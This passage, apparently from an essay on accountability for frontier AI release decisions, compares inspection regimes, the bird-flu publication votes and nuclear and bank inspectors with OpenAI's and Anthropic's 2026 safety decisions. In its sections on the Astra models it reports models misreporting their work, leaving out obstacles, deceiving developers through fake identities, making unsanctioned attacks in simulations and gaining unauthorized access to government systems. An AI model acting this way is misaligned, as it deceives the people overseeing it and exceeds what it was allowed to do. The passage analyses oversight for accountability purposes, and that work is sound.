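One reason was that no inspector could keep 500 requirements in mind, so each concentrated on a favorite few. A nurse might look closely at medical care while a colleague trained in sanitation looked at the kitchen. Suppose a home breaks 25 of 500 requirements, and each of two inspectors has time to check 100, chosen independently. On average, each will find five violations, and only one will appear on both lists. The inspectors will seem to disagree about most of what is wrong with the home, although neither has misapplied a rule. By contrast,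 two inspectors who rate a home on all 31 standards and disagree about one in ten will differ on about three.

The Australian inspectors also talked more, discussing each standard with one another, residents and the home's staff, and they had to defend their ratings. Over many inspections, this gave them a shared idea of what a homelike environment was.

The two countries differed in other ways, and this was not an experiment. Inspectors who talk a lot may also come to share the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. But the study is good evidence that a long list of precise rules can leave inspectors with much discretion, because they choose which rules to enforce.

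The Australian result offers only limited support for broad standards in AI. Australian inspectors could compare hundreds of similar homes, while the people who judge frontier models see perhaps 15 a year, each unlike the last, and have had little chance to develop a shared idea of acceptable risk. A single limit on exploits is also very different from a list of 500 requirements, and two evaluators who used the same procedure should usually agree on the number of exploits.

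A developer's tests of a model's behavior are more like the American list. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has many separate sections, including ones on whether the model respects warnings, resists a planted temptation to cheat, and deceives users about its coding work. A company with a dozen such results still has to decide which should stop a release.

### Two votes on bird flu

Outsiders had trouble judging a similar decision in 2011, about whether to publish research. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, reviewed two papers on whether a dangerous bird flu virus could come to spread among mammals. One came from Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and the other from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin. The board had no threshold to apply, so it had to weigh the value of the research against the chance of misuse. It unanimously recommended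 that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would let others repeat the work.

In March 2012 the board considered revised versions and changed its mind. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. Members said the revised papers were clearer about the danger and that the findings could help health officials watch for a pandemic. Finding a way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them had also proved hard.

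These are respectable reasons, and a board that never changed its mind would be worse. But one of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to officials that they had arranged the agenda and speakers to get the result they wanted. The officials denied it. Outsiders had little chance of finding out who was right, because the board met in private and some of its evidence was classified.

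Outsiders could see from the board's 12 to 6 vote that a third of the experts who had seen all the evidence still objected. They could not have learned this from a statement that "the board supports publication." AI companies could publish the votes of their safety committees with almost no effort, and without revealing anything dangerous about a model.

The review of the papers also came very late, just before publication. By then the laboratories had done the work, and Fouchier had described it at a conference. A policy issued the same month as the second vote required US agencies to look for risky projects among the research they funded. It listed 15 microbes and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. If a project involved at least one item from each list, officials had to review it and weigh its risks and benefits. The government had therefore set a fixed rule for which projects to review,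 but left the decision on each one to officials' judgment.

In 2013 the health department added criteria for funding certain bird flu experiments. The government stopped funding some of this research in 2014 and allowed it again in 2017, under a new framework in which a panel reviewed the riskiest proposals. Two public health researchers, Tom Inglesby and Marc Lipsitch, complained in 2019 that the panel had approved experiments without publishing its reasons. Outsiders could tell from the rules which proposals would get a review, but not whether the panel was reviewing them well.

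### A bar without a number

In the late summer and fall of 2026, OpenAI made three decisions about its Astra models that varied in how much outsiders could check. In August it paused work on the first model, GPT-6 Astra. MacRumors' *OpenAI Delays Next Major AI Model 'Astra' Over Critical Hacking Concerns* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities", which triggered stricter precautions under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI released the model on September 3. Its *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the Critical level and lists the added safeguards, including stricter isolation and monitoring of all the model's internal use.

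OpenAI had published the threshold long before, so outsiders could see why it paused and what it said had changed. They still had to trust its judgment that the new safeguards were good enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that days earlier Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. The two companies had reached opposite conclusions, each using its own criteria, and outsiders couldn't tell which was right.

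The second decision came on September 28, when OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Young (2026), in *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety*, quotes her as saying it fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users. Kanchwala writes in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations.

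OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was probably sincere, because it was expensive. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came just before the company's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He expected people to call it a publicity stunt, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to news of safety problems. The expense is good evidence that the company was worried, but much weaker evidence that it was worried about the right things or would make the same decision again.

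Several experts praised OpenAI's decision to halt a rollout but complained that they could not see how it was made. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University said that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made" and called for independent oversight. He added that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorization. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

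Every carmaker sells cars whose brakes will sometimes fail, and engineers and regulators decide how often is too often. Baronchelli's comparison leaves out that threshold. Baronchelli thought it peculiar that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. OpenAI had not published the equivalent figure.

The missing figure became more important with the third decision, OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the company's safety findings. OpenAI found that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Leaving out obstacles sounds a lot like one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

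| Decision in 2026 | Reason or result OpenAI gave | What outsiders could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| August: pause work on GPT-6 Astra | It could not rule out critical cyber abilities | A published capability threshold |
| September: scrap GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short in two areas of behavior | A "bar" with no stated figure |
| November: release GPT-6.2 Astra | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but worse at reporting obstacles | Published results for the earlier model |

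OpenAI may have had good reasons to release GPT-6.2. The fault may have been milder in that model, or the model may have improved in ways that mattered more. Suppose GPT-6 Astra had scored 90 on honest reporting, the rejected GPT-6.1 had scored 84 and GPT-6.2 had scored 87. Outsiders who knew all three scores could work out that the bar for release was above 84 and no higher than 87. Without the rejected model's score, they can't tell whether its successor met the same bar or a lower one. Companies normally publish detailed results when they release a model, so withholding one tends to leave outsiders less to examine.

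Keeping a pass mark secret would not stop developers from training their models to pass, because they run the tests and already know the mark. Secrecy would only hide it from everyone else. Barez warns that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the problem itself. Guarding against such training requires tests that the developer has not seen.

Outside testers have already reached different conclusions from OpenAI. The company described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, the new model set off about half as many alarms for serious misbehavior. But on the day OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1, Britain's AI Security Institute published a report on GPT-6 Astra, which was already in use. Jackson quotes the report's finding that the model made unsanctioned attacks in simulations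 "at a higher rate" than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers and used them to argue against accurate security reviews.

Both findings can be true, because ordinary coding work offers few temptations to attack anyone and the institute's simulations offered many. The model also often seemed to realize that it was in a simulation. Still, someone who read only OpenAI's summary would have worried less about the model. The Cambridge professor Gina Neff called independent tests like the institute's "critical", because AI companies had shown that people can't rely on the companies alone for safety. But the institute's evaluations are voluntary, as Young notes, so a company could still leave readers with only its own summary.

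A company's record of disclosure also affects how far people should trust its reports about itself. Young reports that OpenAI's models gained unauthorized access to Australian government systems in June. The company learned of the problem in mid-August but didn't tell the government until September 10, when it emailed a public mailbox. It later apologized. People who have reason to doubt a company may not put much trust in even its sound decisions, just as many Americans doubted the FDA's vaccine decisions after the plasma affair.

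### What the staff think

Employees know more than outsiders, and some disagree with their companies' public reassurances. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on November 24 that internal models at both companies had become so powerful that many employees doubted anyone could release them safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates.

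Two dozen people could represent a common view or a small minority at companies with thousands of employees, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The report is therefore better evidence that staff disagree than that the pessimists are right. It still makes a brief public statement that a model is safe less convincing, because such a statement would read the same whether staff were unanimous or split, as with the biosecurity board.

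A company that never releases a model can still take risks with it by using it internally. In August Anthropic disclosed a system called "Model 2", which appeared more powerful than its best public model and which it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

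This information came from a Risk Report. A company that reported only on the models it sold would have had no reason to mention Model 2. Outsiders can also hold Anthropic accountable for the change in its estimate, at least by asking what would make the estimate rise again. But two readers might attach very different probabilities to "low."

### Reading the report or watching the work

Anthropic explains in its Risk Reports why it decided to go ahead with its models. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that no other frontier company did this in a structured way. They also warned that Anthropic would in effect be "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides which parts of each report to remove before publication.

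Under the February version of the policy, an independent reviewer had to examine a report only if it covered a "highly capable" model and Anthropic concluded that it had removed a significant amount from the public version. A "highly capable" model was one that could take over or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter to international security. The reviewer would assess, among other things, whether the missing parts changed the report's conclusions. Anthropic therefore decided whether its own report needed outside review. A later version also let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for outside reviews.

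A third party reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures in its policy, and employees can report suspected violations anonymously. Most staff can read the complete Risk Reports, including what the public version leaves out. These checks make it harder for the company to misstate a fact or skip a step, but they are less useful for judging whether it was right to call a risk low. Laws that require developers to publish frameworks have the same problem.

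Anthropic argued that no established organizations existed to carry out broader reviews. Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic could help create them by promising to hire them. METR's review of the automated-research threshold, which drew on the private version of a Risk Report, has since shown that outside review is possible and useful.

Even so, a reviewer who gets a finished report sees only what its writers chose to include. Amodei has called for companies to go further by accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with some, and he wants a law requiring them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged similar steps across the industry.

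Embedded evaluators would help most with decisions that depend on judgment. An outside tester can check an exploit count by running the test again. But finding out whether executives took a worrying result seriously requires knowing what they saw, who objected and whether they changed the test after a model failed it. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI in September could have said what the standard was and whether it was the same in November.

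Being watched may also improve the judgment itself if people expect it before they decide. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on this. People tend to think more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. If they learn this only after committing themselves, they mostly look for ways to defend what they have done. Having an evaluator attend the early discussions is more like the first situation, while having someone review a finished Risk Report may be closer to the second.

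Other industries have used similar arrangements for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and moves them after several years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. Bank regulators have had more visible trouble keeping that distance. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed fired her in 2012 and disputed her account. An evaluator invited in by an AI company may lack the legal powers and job security that her colleagues had at a public agency.

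An evaluator's findings are also of little use to the public if the company can stop her from publishing them. She could report that a model scored 84 when the company's own limit was 85, or that a third of the safety committee voted against its release, without revealing how the model finds software flaws. A law requiring embedded evaluators could guarantee their right to publish at least that much, and could have someone other than the company choose and pay them.
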